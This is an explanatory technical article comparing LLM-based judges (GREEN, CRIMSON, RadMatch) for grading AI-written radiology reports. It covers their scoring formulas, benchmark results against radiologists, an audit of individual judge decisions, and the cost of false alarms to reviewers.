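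The trained MedGemma's results are almost the same as those of CRIMSON, another version of MedGemma trained on 140,000 pairs. This suggests that a small, balanced training set can work about as well as a much larger one. However, Sonnet 4.5 wrote its guidelines for creating the training pairs after analysing the ReEvalMed test pairs. The team prohibited it from copying or paraphrasing them, but the models still learned from definitions drawn from the test later used to evaluate them.

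The team also tested the trained MedGemma on 50 pairs from another collection of chest X-ray reports, and it got all of them right. This is weak evidence that the training carries over, because the reports were short and simple, and the untrained MedGemma had already caught every error in these pairs and accepted 92% of the harmless differences.

### What false alarms cost a reviewer

A hospital or developer could use a judge to decide which reports a radiologist should read again. The two rates then determine how much reading the judge saves and how many dangerous reports it lets through. If p is the share of reports with a significant error, D is discrimination and R is robustness, the share of flagged reports that truly have a significant error is

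pD / (pD + (1 − p)(1 − R))

If 100 of 1,000 reports contained a significant error and the other 900 had only harmless differences, GPT-5.1 with one pass would flag an average of 98.5 of the bad reports and about 517 (57.5%) of the harmless ones. This example assumes the 10% error rate and assumes that each judge would perform as it did on ReEvalMed.

| Judge | Reports flagged | Share of flags that are truly bad | Bad reports missed |
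|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one pass | 616 | 16% | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-5.1, two passes | 370 | 26% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one pass | 236 | 39% | 8 or 9 |
| Trained MedGemma-4B, one pass | 256 | 30% | 24 or 25 |
| GREEN | 580 | 9% | 46 or 47 |

GREEN's flags would be no better than choosing reports at random, since 10% of all the reports are bad. Reading all 1,000 reports would take about 44 hours at 160 seconds each, as in the hospital study by Huang and colleagues. Reading only the reports GPT-5.1 flagged would take 27 hours, and reading only those Sonnet 4.5 flagged would take about 10.

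Sonnet 4.5 looks better by most measures, but it would miss about seven more dangerous reports than GPT-5.1. Whether catching those reports is worth 17 hours of a radiologist's time depends on what the errors are, and ReEvalMed's labels don't distinguish a missed tension pneumothorax from any other significant error. The extra reading may also be less useful than it appears, because a radiologist who finds that five out of six warnings are false may start to read the flagged reports less carefully.

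The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how many reports contain a significant error. If 1% of reports had one, only 2% of GPT-5.1's flags and 5% of Sonnet 4.5's would be real. If half did, the figures would be 63% and 85%. Ghafouri did a similar calculation for the strongest of six judges of AI agents. That judge had far fewer false alarms than either model here, but only 25% of its warnings would be real at an error rate of 1%, rising to 63% at 5%.

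The rates may also change outside the test. Each ReEvalMed pair has one targeted change, while a real AI draft may differ from a radiologist's report in a dozen places, and each difference could cause a false alarm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared planted omissions with real AI-written clinical notes and found that both detection and false alarms rose steeply on the real notes. A hospital would therefore have to measure a judge's rates on its own reports before estimating the workload.

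## CRIMSON: weighting errors by the danger to the patient

GREEN penalises candidate B no more for denying a tension pneumothorax than for any other significant error. Most of the earlier judges either count all errors alike or sort them into significant and insignificant. FineRadScore has four grades of severity, but its language model assigns them without guidelines from clinicians. In *CRIMSON*, released in March 2026, a group from Harvard Medical School and several hospitals tried to build a judge for chest X-ray reports that weights errors by their danger to the patient. They wrote severity guidelines with chest radiologists and put the guidelines into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the scan when these are available.

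### Four weights

The model first lists the abnormal findings in each report, ignoring the normal ones, and gives each finding one of four weights.

| Level | Weight | Effect on care | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Needs immediate treatment or threatens life | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Changes the patient's care, but not at once | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
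| Not actionable | 0.25 | Very little, but worth recording | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck), correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | None | Wear in the spine, a winding aorta |

The weight can depend on the patient. Aortic calcification weighs 0 at age 75 but may weigh 0.5 at 25, when it is unusually early. Radiologists also differ in whether they mention changes expected with age, so a judge that penalised a candidate report for omitting them would partly be measuring reporting style.

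The model then compares the two lists and records omissions and unsupported findings. For findings on both lists, it checks the location, severity, appearance, measurements, certainty, comparison with earlier scans, and whether the diagnosis goes too far or not far enough.

An error in one of these details carries a penalty of 0.5 if it could change treatment and no penalty otherwise. Naming the wrong lung or writing "small" instead of "large" is penalized, but there is no penalty for writing "tiny" instead of "small", or "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe. For lung nodules under 6 mm, the guidelines treat a size error of more than 2 mm as significant, and for larger nodules the limit is 4 mm.

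### The formula

A finding that appears in both reports, with weight w and errors of detail adding up to e, earns

credit = w × w / (w + e)

With no errors of detail it earns its full weight. One significant error reduces the credit for an urgent finding from 1 to 0.67, and for an actionable one from 0.5 to 0.25. The score for the whole report is

S = (C − F) / W

where C is the total credit, F is the total weight of the unsupported findings, and W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference. Omissions lower the score because they add to W but not to C.

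For the 75-year-old patient, the pneumothorax with its shift has a weight of 1, the effusion 0.5 and the calcification 0, so W is 1.5. Candidate A reports the pneumothorax and the effusion correctly and scores 1.5/1.5, or 1.0. Candidate B earns credit only for the effusion and scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, compared with 0.67 under GREEN. Adding the eight routine normal findings, which raised B's GREEN score to 0.91, would leave its CRIMSON score at 0.33.

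If S is negative, a second formula keeps the score above −1. With x = F − C,

score = −x / (1 + x)

If a candidate report for the same patient included the effusion and two invented urgent findings, x would be 1.5 and the score would be −0.6. Each additional invented finding would bring the score closer to −1 without reaching it.

If the reference has no weighted findings, W is 0 and the division is impossible. The candidate then scores 1 if it adds no weighted findings. Otherwise, the second formula applies.

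### Why zero means a normal template

Radiologists often start from a template that describes a normal scan and edit it to add what they see. The template contains no abnormal findings, so C and F are both 0, and it scores 0 for any patient with an abnormality that carries weight. A draft scores above 0 if its correct findings outweigh its false ones, and one that scores below 0 would probably take longer to correct than the template. When Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON on the AI drafts in RadEvalExpert, the scores averaged about −0.03, so by this measure the typical draft saved a radiologist no work.

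The fixed zero makes scores hard to compare between patients. A template scores 0 for a patient with a tension pneumothorax and also for one whose only abnormality is a cervical rib, since it misses everything in both cases. A report that invents a cervical rib in a healthy patient scores −0.2, well below candidate B's 0.33, although B denies an emergency. A developer who asked radiologists to review the lowest-scoring drafts first would send them the report with the invented rib before the one that denies the pneumothorax. Adding up the error weights without dividing by W would give the right order, because B's error weighs 1 and the invented rib weighs 0.25.

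Even for a single patient, an urgent finding may weigh too little. The team writes that missing a life-threatening abnormality "should dominate the evaluation", but an urgent finding weighs only twice as much as an actionable one. If the reference lists a tension pneumothorax, a moderate effusion, a nodule and a consolidation, W is 2.5. A candidate that misses only the pneumothorax then scores 0.60, which is higher than the 0.40 for one that reports only the pneumothorax.

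The partial credit can also be generous. If candidate A had put the pneumothorax on the right instead of the left, it would still score 0.78. The team gives partial credit because such a draft still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This reasoning holds only if a radiologist checks the image before anyone acts on the report.

### Significant errors on ReXVal

The team first compared CRIMSON with the six radiologists' counts of significant errors on ReXVal. They analysed the candidates in four groups of 50, one for each metric used to select them. The table gives Kendall's tau.

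| Candidates selected by | GREEN score | CRIMSON score | GREEN error count | CRIMSON error count | CRIMSON weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON scored higher than GREEN in two groups and lower in the other two, and all four differences were much smaller than the uncertainty. This is a modest result, since CRIMSON runs on GPT-5.2 and GREEN uses a far smaller model.

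Weighting the errors (last column) raised the tau of CRIMSON's own error count in every group, by 0.04 to 0.08. The team takes this as evidence that a judge should model how serious each error is. However, the ReXVal radiologists graded errors on only two levels, and the comparison used only the errors they called significant. Any scheme that gives trivial errors less weight should follow a count of significant errors more closely, so the improvement doesn't show that four levels are better than two or that the weights are the right size.

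CRIMSON's scores also vary from run to run, and the team averaged five runs for this test. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the judging five times, only 62% of the ReXVal candidates got the same score every time, and at least one candidate's score moved by a full point. The average over all 200 candidates hardly changed. A developer can therefore rely more on CRIMSON's average for a large set of reports than on its score for any one report.

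### RadJudge: thirty hard cases

Correlations can hide failures on the cases that matter most, so the team also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 short tests in ten categories. Each test has a reference and two or more candidates, and three chest radiologists had to agree on the correct order. A judge passes if it ranks the candidates in that order or, when the radiologists considered them equivalent, gives them scores within 0.01 of each other.

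CRIMSON passed all 30 tests. GREEN came second with 10, followed by CheXbert, RadCliQ-v1 and RaTEScore with 8 each. The table breaks down the scores of four of the earlier metrics by category, with three tests in each.

| Category | GREEN | CheXbert | RadCliQ-v1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising false findings | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient's age and reason for the scan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
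| Handling of normal findings | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical practicality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnostic precision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Clinical significance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial credit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One test concerns a report that omits aortic atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty and calcified deposits in the aorta. *CRIMSON*'s code page gives a similar example, in which the reference report lists atelectasis, a mildly enlarged heart and atherosclerosis, and the candidate lists only the first two. The omission is harmless in an 82-year-old having a routine check before surgery, but in a 25-year-old with chest pain it may change what the doctor does next. If the atelectasis has a weight of 0.25 and the enlarged heart 0.5, the candidate scores 1.0 for the older patient. For the younger patient,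 the atherosclerosis adds 0.5 to W and the score falls to 0.60. None of the earlier metrics passed any test of this kind. They use only the two reports, so they must give the candidate the same score for both patients.

Three other tests check whether a judge gives a candidate report a higher score for mentioning normal findings. GREEN, whose score rises with every matching normal statement, failed all three.

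A third test compares errors with different consequences. For example, RadJudge compares a report that omits an urgent finding with one that invents a benign finding. GREEN also failed all three tests of clinical significance, perhaps because nearly all errors in its training data were labeled significant.

These are real weaknesses in the earlier metrics, but the margin of 30 to 10 is little evidence of how the judges would compare on ordinary reports. Several categories, including patient context, normal findings and partial credit, correspond directly to features the team had built into CRIMSON, so a perfect result shows that GPT-5.2 follows the guidelines in its prompt. Random guessing would pass about half of the tests with two candidates and a strict order. All the earlier metrics did worse than that overall, so the tests must either include many errors that those metrics rank wrongly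 or often require near-identical scores, which a metric like BERTScore almost never gives to two different texts.

### RadPref: one hundred pairs of reports

RadPref, a broader benchmark from the same team, has 100 reference reports from the ReXGradient-160K collection, each with two candidate reports. Three chest radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference) and marked its errors and how serious each one was.

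For each pair, the team compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between a judge's scores. CRIMSON had the highest agreement of the metrics they tested, with a tau of 0.64 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Corbière and colleagues reproduced both figures. They also noticed that every released pair compares a report from MedGemma, Google's open medical model, with one from a GPT model, although the original team describes a wider mixture that includes randomly chosen human reports. If one model's reports are usually better, a judge could do well partly by recognising which model wrote each report.

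The same radiologists' error counts give a less favourable picture. Corbière and colleagues compared several judges with them and found these taus:

| Judge | Significant errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GREEN | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| RadFact | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.77 | 0.89 |

CRIMSON has no advantage here over GREEN, or even over SRR-BERT, which only compares lists of labels. This is partly because an overall score isn't the same thing as an error count, a mismatch that also affected other judges, and because CRIMSON is designed to weight some significant errors more heavily than others. Still, the radiologists agreed with each other closely enough to show that a judge could have done much better on the counts. CRIMSON's advantage seems to lie in predicting which of two reports a radiologist would prefer.

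In RadPref, when GPT-5.2 and a radiologist both found an error of the same type, they gave it the same severity level in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were by one level, but that is enough to halve an urgent finding's weight. These percentages exclude errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

*CRIMSON*'s software uses a version of MedGemma by default, so many users will not be running GPT-5.2. The team trained this version to imitate CRIMSON so that hospitals could keep reports on their own computers. Its severity ratings matched the radiologists' in 74% to 80% of cases, only slightly less often than GPT-5.2's. Its training labels came from GPT-5, so, like GREEN, it may have inherited mistakes from the model that labeled its training data.

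### Results on other teams' data

The same group developed the severity guidelines, the judge and both new benchmarks. Chest radiologists took part in all of this work, but it also reflects the group's view of what a good report is, including the decision to ignore normal findings. A radiologist who disagreed might have chosen different tests.

Agreement was much lower on RadEvalExpert, which another team marked. Corbière and colleagues measured a tau of 0.23 between CRIMSON's scores and significant errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* reports 0.20 to 0.26 for CRIMSON's prompt on three other language models, lower than GREEN's prompt on all three. The results on RadJudge and RadPref are therefore a poor guide to how well CRIMSON ranks AI drafts from other sources. The drop doesn't prove that CRIMSON's developers fitted it to their own benchmarks, because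 other judges also did worse on RadEvalExpert.

The software used to run CRIMSON can also disable part of the method. Corbière and colleagues found that the copy in the RadEval package does not pass the patient's age or the reason for the scan to the model, so they had to add both. Without this information, the model lacks the context to judge whether a calcified aorta is normal for the patient.

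### What CRIMSON loses by ignoring normal findings

Leaving out normal findings protects CRIMSON's score from padding and from differences in house style, such as those in Jeong and colleagues' rewording test. The drawback is that some scans are ordered to rule out a problem, and the score then ignores the normal finding that answers the question.

Corbière and colleagues give the example of the statement "no pulmonary embolism" when a doctor has asked about that condition. CRIMSON deducts nothing from a candidate report that omits the statement, because the finding is normal. If the candidate got everything else right, it would score 1.0.

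The same thing can happen with chest X-rays, which CRIMSON was designed for. After a lung biopsy, doctors often order an X-ray to check that the needle has not caused a pneumothorax. A draft that described the heart and spine and left out the pleural space would be useless to them, but it could still get a perfect score.

CRIMSON also gives the same score to a report that wrongly denies a finding and one that doesn't mention it. Candidate B states that there is no left pneumothorax. Without that sentence, B would still score 0.33, because the judge records one missing urgent finding either way. The false denial is more dangerous because a doctor who suspects a pneumothorax may stop looking after reading that there is none, but may call the radiologist or look at the image if the report doesn't mention it.

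CRIMSON already receives the reason for the scan, so it could use this to identify which normal findings matter. It could give "no pulmonary embolism" a high weight when the doctor has asked about an embolism and no weight otherwise. Corbière and colleagues took this approach in their own judge, RadMatch.

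## RadMatch: radiologists audit a judge's individual decisions

Corbière and colleagues, most of them at the French company Raidium, released the judge RadMatch in September 2026 and revised it in November. Unlike CRIMSON, RadMatch extracts normal findings as well as abnormal ones, and it ranks their importance by the reason for the scan. It also saves every decision behind its error count, so a radiologist can check whether each counted error is real. The team had radiologists check 1,091 decisions.

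### Extracting, matching and grading findings

RadMatch uses a language model in each of its three stages. In the first, the model reads the reference and candidate reports separately and lists the findings in each. For every finding, it records the wording, whether the finding is normal or abnormal, the side of the body, any change since an earlier scan and any measurements, and assigns one of four significance tiers.

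| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Threatens life, so the doctor must know within minutes | Pneumothorax, acute pulmonary embolism |
| Urgent | Needs attention within hours or days | Pulmonary oedema, pneumonia with consolidation |
| Notable | Needs follow-up, further tests or treatment | Moderate pleural effusion, enlarged heart |
| Routine | Needs none of these | Uncomplicated aortic calcification, "liver unremarkable" |

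The first three tiers count as significant. The tier of a normal finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. After a lung biopsy, "no pneumothorax" is critical, so a draft that omits it has a significant error. On a general check-up the same statement is routine, and a draft isn't penalized for omitting it.

In the second stage, the model matches findings that describe the same thing. One finding can match several, as when the reference has "moderate bilateral pleural effusions" and the candidate describes the left and right effusions separately. Opposite statements also match, so "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" count as one contradiction rather than an omission and a second unmatched finding. A program then checks that every finding is either in a match or on a list of unmatched findings, and repeats the step if not. It does not check whether the matches make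 clinical sense.

The third stage compares matched findings on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, comparison with earlier scans, and measurement. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor if the candidate is still partly right. For example, writing "mild" instead of "moderate" is minor, but writing "trace" instead of "large" is major. A wrong size for a lung nodule is major if it puts the nodule on the wrong side of 6 or 8 mm, where guidelines change the recommended follow-up. Fixed rules grade differences in status, side and most numbers, and the language model grades the rest.

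RadMatch then counts the errors. A reference finding adds one error if the candidate omits it, contradicts it or differs from it in a major way, but omitting a routine normal statement is not an error. An abnormal finding in the candidate with no match in the reference also adds one error. Each error takes the highest tier of the findings involved. For example, "No pulmonary edema" in the candidate may be a routine statement in itself, but it becomes an urgent error if the reference reports oedema. RadMatch reports two totals, one for all errors and one for significant errors.

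### One error each, but only one that matters

The reference for the 75-year-old patient has three findings. The extraction rules treat an abnormality and its pressure on nearby structures as one finding, so the pneumothorax and the mediastinal shift are counted together.

| Reference finding | Tier | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large left pneumothorax with mediastinal shift | Critical | Correct | Contradicted |
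| Moderate right pleural effusion | Notable | Correct | Correct |
| Mild aortic calcification | Routine | Omitted | Correct |
| **All errors** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Significant errors** | | 0 | 1 |

This assumes that the model recognises A's paraphrases. It might grade "fluid collection" as a vaguer diagnosis than "pleural effusion", but the difference would be minor and would not add to either total.

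The significant-error count separates the harmless report from the dangerous one, but it does not measure how dangerous an error is. If B had described the pneumothorax correctly and omitted the effusion, it would still have one significant error. CRIMSON would score that version 0.67, compared with 0.33 for the actual candidate B. RadMatch does record that B contradicted a critical finding, and a developer can count only critical and urgent errors. Doing so lowers RadMatch's tau on ReXVal from 0.79 to 0.47. This drop is expected because the radiologists' totals include every small error.

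### CT reports with planted errors

The public datasets in which radiologists had counted each report's errors covered only chest X-rays, so Corbière and colleagues built one for CT, called MetricEval-BodyCT. It is based on 100 reports from several American centres, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A commercial language model wrote three versions of each report, with zero to seven deliberate errors in each version. All the errors were supposed to be clinically significant.

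The three versions share a style and are about the same length, which removes a shortcut that had inflated many judges' measured agreement with radiologists. On ReXVal, the candidate's word count alone has a tau of 0.59 with the radiologists' error counts. On MetricEval-BodyCT, its tau is 0.02, and BLEU and BERTScore do hardly better, at 0.02 and 0.05.

Two of four board-certified radiologists read each of the 300 candidates against its reference, without knowing which errors the model had planted. In the 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors, 57% of them unsupported findings. Sixteen candidates had no planted errors, and in the 32 readings of these, the radiologists logged only three errors, all insignificant.

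The radiologists disagreed with the test's designers about which errors matter, marking only 29% of the logged errors significant. They also agreed with each other less on significant errors (a tau of 0.40) than on total errors (0.69).

The difference is partly due to small counts. The radiologists marked an average of 0.77 significant errors per reading, so one changed judgement can easily create or break a tie between two reports. But some difference remains when ties are set aside. The radiologists then put about 90% of pairs in the same order on total errors and 76% on significant ones, according to the dataset's page, *MetricEval-BodyCT* (2026). Their counts of unsupported findings agreed closely, with a tau of 0.82. So they mostly saw the same unsupported findings and differed over whether those findings would change a patient's care.

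Radiologists agreed more on RadPref, where their tau on significant errors was 0.77. Some disagreements are also about things other than significance. In their own small reader study, Schwartz and colleagues found that readers agreed least on false findings.

### Matching experts who disagree

RadMatch's tau with the radiologists' significant errors on MetricEval-BodyCT was 0.45, averaged over the two readers. The team describes this as reaching inter-expert agreement, meaning that RadMatch's ranking was about as close to a radiologist's as another radiologist's was. A better judge may still be possible.

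Suppose each report has a true number of significant errors, and each radiologist's count is that number plus independent random mistakes. If the two radiologists' counts had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.40, a perfect judge's counts would have a correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63, with each radiologist's. This correlation would be higher because only one of the two sets of counts would contain mistakes. Tau behaves somewhat differently, but a judge can still agree with the radiologists more than they agree with each other and have room to improve.

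The radiologists may instead have different ideas of what changes a patient's care. In that case there is no single true number, and a judge that agreed perfectly with one radiologist would disagree with the other. Two readings per report are too few to tell these explanations apart. A hospital that wanted to use the judge would first need its radiologists to agree on what counts as changing a patient's care.

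The same difficulty arises outside medicine. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched the most common label more often on turns where the people agreed more. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how much people disagree about the test cases.

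RadMatch fell short of the CT radiologists on the targets where they agreed better with each other. It reached 0.53 on total errors, compared with 0.69 between radiologists. The radiologists also ranked each study's three candidates by how faithful they were to the reference, and RadMatch reached 0.51 on that ranking, compared with 0.65 between radiologists. *MetricEval-BodyCT* names the faithfulness ranking as the primary target, while the November version of the paper names significant errors. Significant errors is the only one of the dataset's four targets on which RadMatch matches the radiologists.

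### Four benchmarks

RadMatch, running on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, had the highest tau of the published judges on all four of the team's benchmarks.

| Benchmark and target | Radiologists with each other | RadMatch | CRIMSON | GREEN | RadFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total errors | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | – | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
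| RadPref, significant errors | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

RadMatch has an advantage in this comparison because its column is an error count, while the other three are overall scores. GREEN's raw error count had already reached 0.79 on ReXVal, the same as RadMatch. RadMatch and CRIMSON tied at 0.64 when compared with radiologists' preferences between two RadPref reports, but CRIMSON had the higher Pearson correlation (0.82 to 0.76). RadMatch did not rank 26 of the 100 pairs because it gave both reports the same count.

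Pooling also explains part of RadMatch's large lead on RadEvalExpert, the set of real AI drafts. The benchmark's own procedure for comparing candidates within studies still mixes pairs from different patients, and under that procedure RadMatch led CRIMSON by 0.27. When the team compared only candidates for the same image, the lead shrank to 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.20.

RadMatch's error counts are close to the radiologists' on some datasets and far off on others. On ReXVal, both averaged 1.17 significant errors per report. On RadEvalExpert, the radiologists averaged 3.94 and RadMatch averaged 2.18, so a developer relying on RadMatch there would think the drafts had little more than half as many significant errors as the radiologists found.

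### The audit of 1,091 decisions

Three radiologists audited RadMatch's decisions on AI-written reports from 60 studies, 48 of them CT scans, and confirmed or corrected each decision. Each study had one reviewer.

| RadMatch's decision | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| Two findings match, or a finding has no match | 98.5% |
| A finding has no error | 99.4% |
| A counted error is an error of some kind | 93.6% |
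| An error is insignificant | 86.2% |
| An error is significant | 75.0% |

RadMatch was therefore very good at lining up the two reports and good at spotting errors, but much weaker at deciding which errors matter. Of the 100 errors it labelled significant, the radiologists kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four. Their corrected count was 88 significant errors, including ten that RadMatch had labelled insignificant and three that it had missed.

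These mistakes partly cancel out when added up. RadMatch's total number of significant errors was within one of the corrected total in 53 of the 60 studies, even though a quarter of its individual decisions were wrong by the radiologists' standard. A developer comparing average scores might never notice the wrong decisions, but they would directly affect a doctor who relied on one.

The radiologists upheld 23 of 28 significant calls on chest CT but only 43 of 61 on abdominal CT. They confirmed 99.7% of all attribute grades, but nearly all of those grades were "no difference". Where RadMatch had recorded a minor or major difference, they agreed with the grade 73% of the time overall and only 47% on abdominal CT.

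The audit probably overstates RadMatch's accuracy, because the radiologists saw each decision before giving their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they have already seen. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that the rates measure how often the radiologists accepted a decision on review, not how often it matched an unaided reading. Errors missing from the record are especially easy to overlook, because reviewers must notice them unprompted. The three that the radiologists added are therefore best treated as a minimum.

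Because only one radiologist reviewed each study, the audit also cannot separate RadMatch's mistakes from ordinary disagreement between radiologists. Another radiologist might have accepted some of the 25 rejected calls or rejected some of the 75 accepted ones. The 95% interval for the significant calls is also wide, from 65% to 85%. The audit covered only the comparison of two texts, so it could not reveal mistakes in the reference itself.

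RadMatch's saved record makes it possible to trace mistakes to a stage. The team examined the 20 ReXVal reports on which RadMatch, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, differed most from the radiologists. They used Gemma, another language model, to choose explanations from a fixed list. Gemma attributed five of the disagreements to overrating a difference, four to splitting one clinical judgement into several errors, four to grading a significant difference as minor, and three to matching findings too leniently.

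### Eight models and one short prompt

Corbière and colleagues also ran RadMatch on eight language models. Six agreed with the radiologists about equally well on chest X-ray reports. On ReXVal, Gemma 4 31B and the older GPT-4.1 both had a tau of 0.79, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.80. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were not clearly better. Letting Gemma reason before answering made the judging almost eight times slower and changed its tau by 0.004.

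The smallest model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, could not follow the procedure reliably on CT. It counted an average of 10.97 errors per report on MetricEval-BodyCT, while the other seven models averaged between 2.2 and 2.9. Its matches often failed the bookkeeping check. When retries also fail, RadMatch treats any finding still unaccounted for as unmatched, so a finding that appears in both reports can count twice, as an omission and as an unsupported finding.

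Models with the same tau can still differ in how many errors they count. GPT-4.1 found 1.62 errors per ReXVal report and Opus 5.5 found 1.41. Error counts for two report generators are therefore comparable only if the same model judged both.

A much simpler method did just as well on most benchmarks. The team gave Gemma both reports and asked in a single prompt for the number of clinically significant errors.

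| Benchmark and target | RadMatch | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total errors | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| RadPref, total errors | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, total errors | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Splitting the task into stages therefore did not improve rankings overall, and the single prompt was clearly better on total CT errors. Much of RadMatch's lead over the earlier judges must come from using a capable model and reporting an error count. A developer who only wants to rank reports has little reason to use the longer procedure.

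The single prompt was supposed to count only significant errors, but it did this worse than RadMatch. On MetricEval-BodyCT its average count was 2.40, close to the radiologists' total of 2.64 and about three times their 0.77 significant errors. Its tau was 0.42 with their significant errors and 0.46 with their insignificant ones, so it hardly distinguished the two. RadMatch averaged 1.15, with taus of 0.45 and 0.17. On RadEvalExpert, however, the single prompt's average of 3.43 was closer than RadMatch's to the radiologists' 3.94.

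The main gain from RadMatch's longer procedure is that people can inspect its decisions. When a single prompt returns a count of three, a radiologist has only the two reports to check it against. RadMatch lists the three findings, the text it matched them with and the reason for each grade. With this detail, the radiologists in the audit could reject a quarter of the "significant" grades while accepting nearly all of the underlying matches.

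### Comparing AI models with a fixed normal report

The team then used RadMatch to evaluate report generators against a deliberately crude baseline. For each collection of scans, they assembled one normal report from the most common normal wording in the training data and used it for every patient. This template contains almost no unsupported claims but omits nearly every abnormality. A generator that uses the image should do better than this baseline.

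| Collection | Template's significant errors per report | Best model's | Models clearly better than the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-CT, abdomen | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 of 10 |
| AMOS-MM, abdomen and pelvis CT | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 of 10 |
| CT-RATE, chest | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest, CT | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-ray | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus, chest X-ray | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 of 10 |
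| IU-Xray, chest X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |

In 38 of the 41 combinations of CT model and collection, the model made more significant errors than the template. It made fewer in two and tied with the template in one. Chest X-ray models did better, although none clearly beat the template on IU-Xray, where most scans are normal and the template is often right.

Unsupported findings account for most of the CT result. On Merlin-CT, the best model, nnFoundationViT, missed or contradicted 4.07 significant findings per report, 1.27 fewer than the template, but it also added 1.31 unsupported or wrong claims, which cancelled the improvement. The template conveyed only 1% of the significant findings, compared with 24.5% for nnFoundationViT, so it is not safer for the patient. The comparison counts a missed tumour and an invented one equally, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the invented one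 if a radiologist will look at the image anyway.

The team tested how much this choice matters. Seven of the 41 CT runs beat the template when an unsupported claim counted half as much as a missed finding, and 13 did when it counted a quarter as much. Most runs failed to beat the template even with this lighter penalty for unsupported claims.

### When an unsupported finding is real

RadMatch treats any finding the reference report doesn't mention as absent, so some of the findings it marks as unsupported could be correct ones that the radiologist left out. In one chest CT, it counted four significant errors against a model, one of them for reporting a catheter running into the stomach. The patient was on a breathing tube, so the catheter may well have been there even though the radiologist didn't mention it.

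Radiologists leave some findings out of their reports. Jeong and colleagues describe some who list every normal and abnormal finding and others who report only the few abnormalities most likely to affect treatment. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two board-certified radiologists re-examined X-rays from the CheXpert collection for three findings. In 43.8% of cases, the original report did not mention an enlarged heart that at least one of them had seen. This was the highest omission rate of the three findings, and it included hearts that only one radiologist considered probably enlarged.

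Corbière and colleagues calculated that the best model would match the template if 3% of the unsupported claims were acceptable on Merlin-CT, 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM. If the acceptable claims were true findings that the reference had omitted, these thresholds would fall by about half, to roughly 2%, 22% and 35%. Each such finding would remove an error from the model and add one to the template, which had missed it too.

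These thresholds are not directly comparable with the 43.8%, which is the share of real findings that reports left out. The thresholds concern the share of a model's extra claims that are real, and that share would be low for a model that made claims at random, however much radiologists omitted. Nobody checked the claims against the CT images, but where each model reported atelectasis gives some indication of whether its claims are real. CT-CHAT reported it in 57% of the scans whose reference mentions it and in 49% of the others, so its claims seem to have little to do with the image. NV-Reason-CT reported it in 47% and 11% respectively, so its extra claims are more likely to include real findings.

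RadMatch's bias may also favour the template. On MetricEval-BodyCT, where most errors were unsupported findings, it counted about 50% more significant errors than the radiologists. If it also overrates unsupported findings in real drafts, this hurts the models' scores more than the template's, because the template contains very few such findings.

With a threshold of 2% or 3%, the result for the best model on Merlin-CT could easily reverse. The failures of the weakest models are much more certain. In seven of the 41 CT runs, the model missed at least as many significant findings as the template did, so it would not beat the template even if none of its unsupported claims counted as errors.

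## Training report generators on a judge's score

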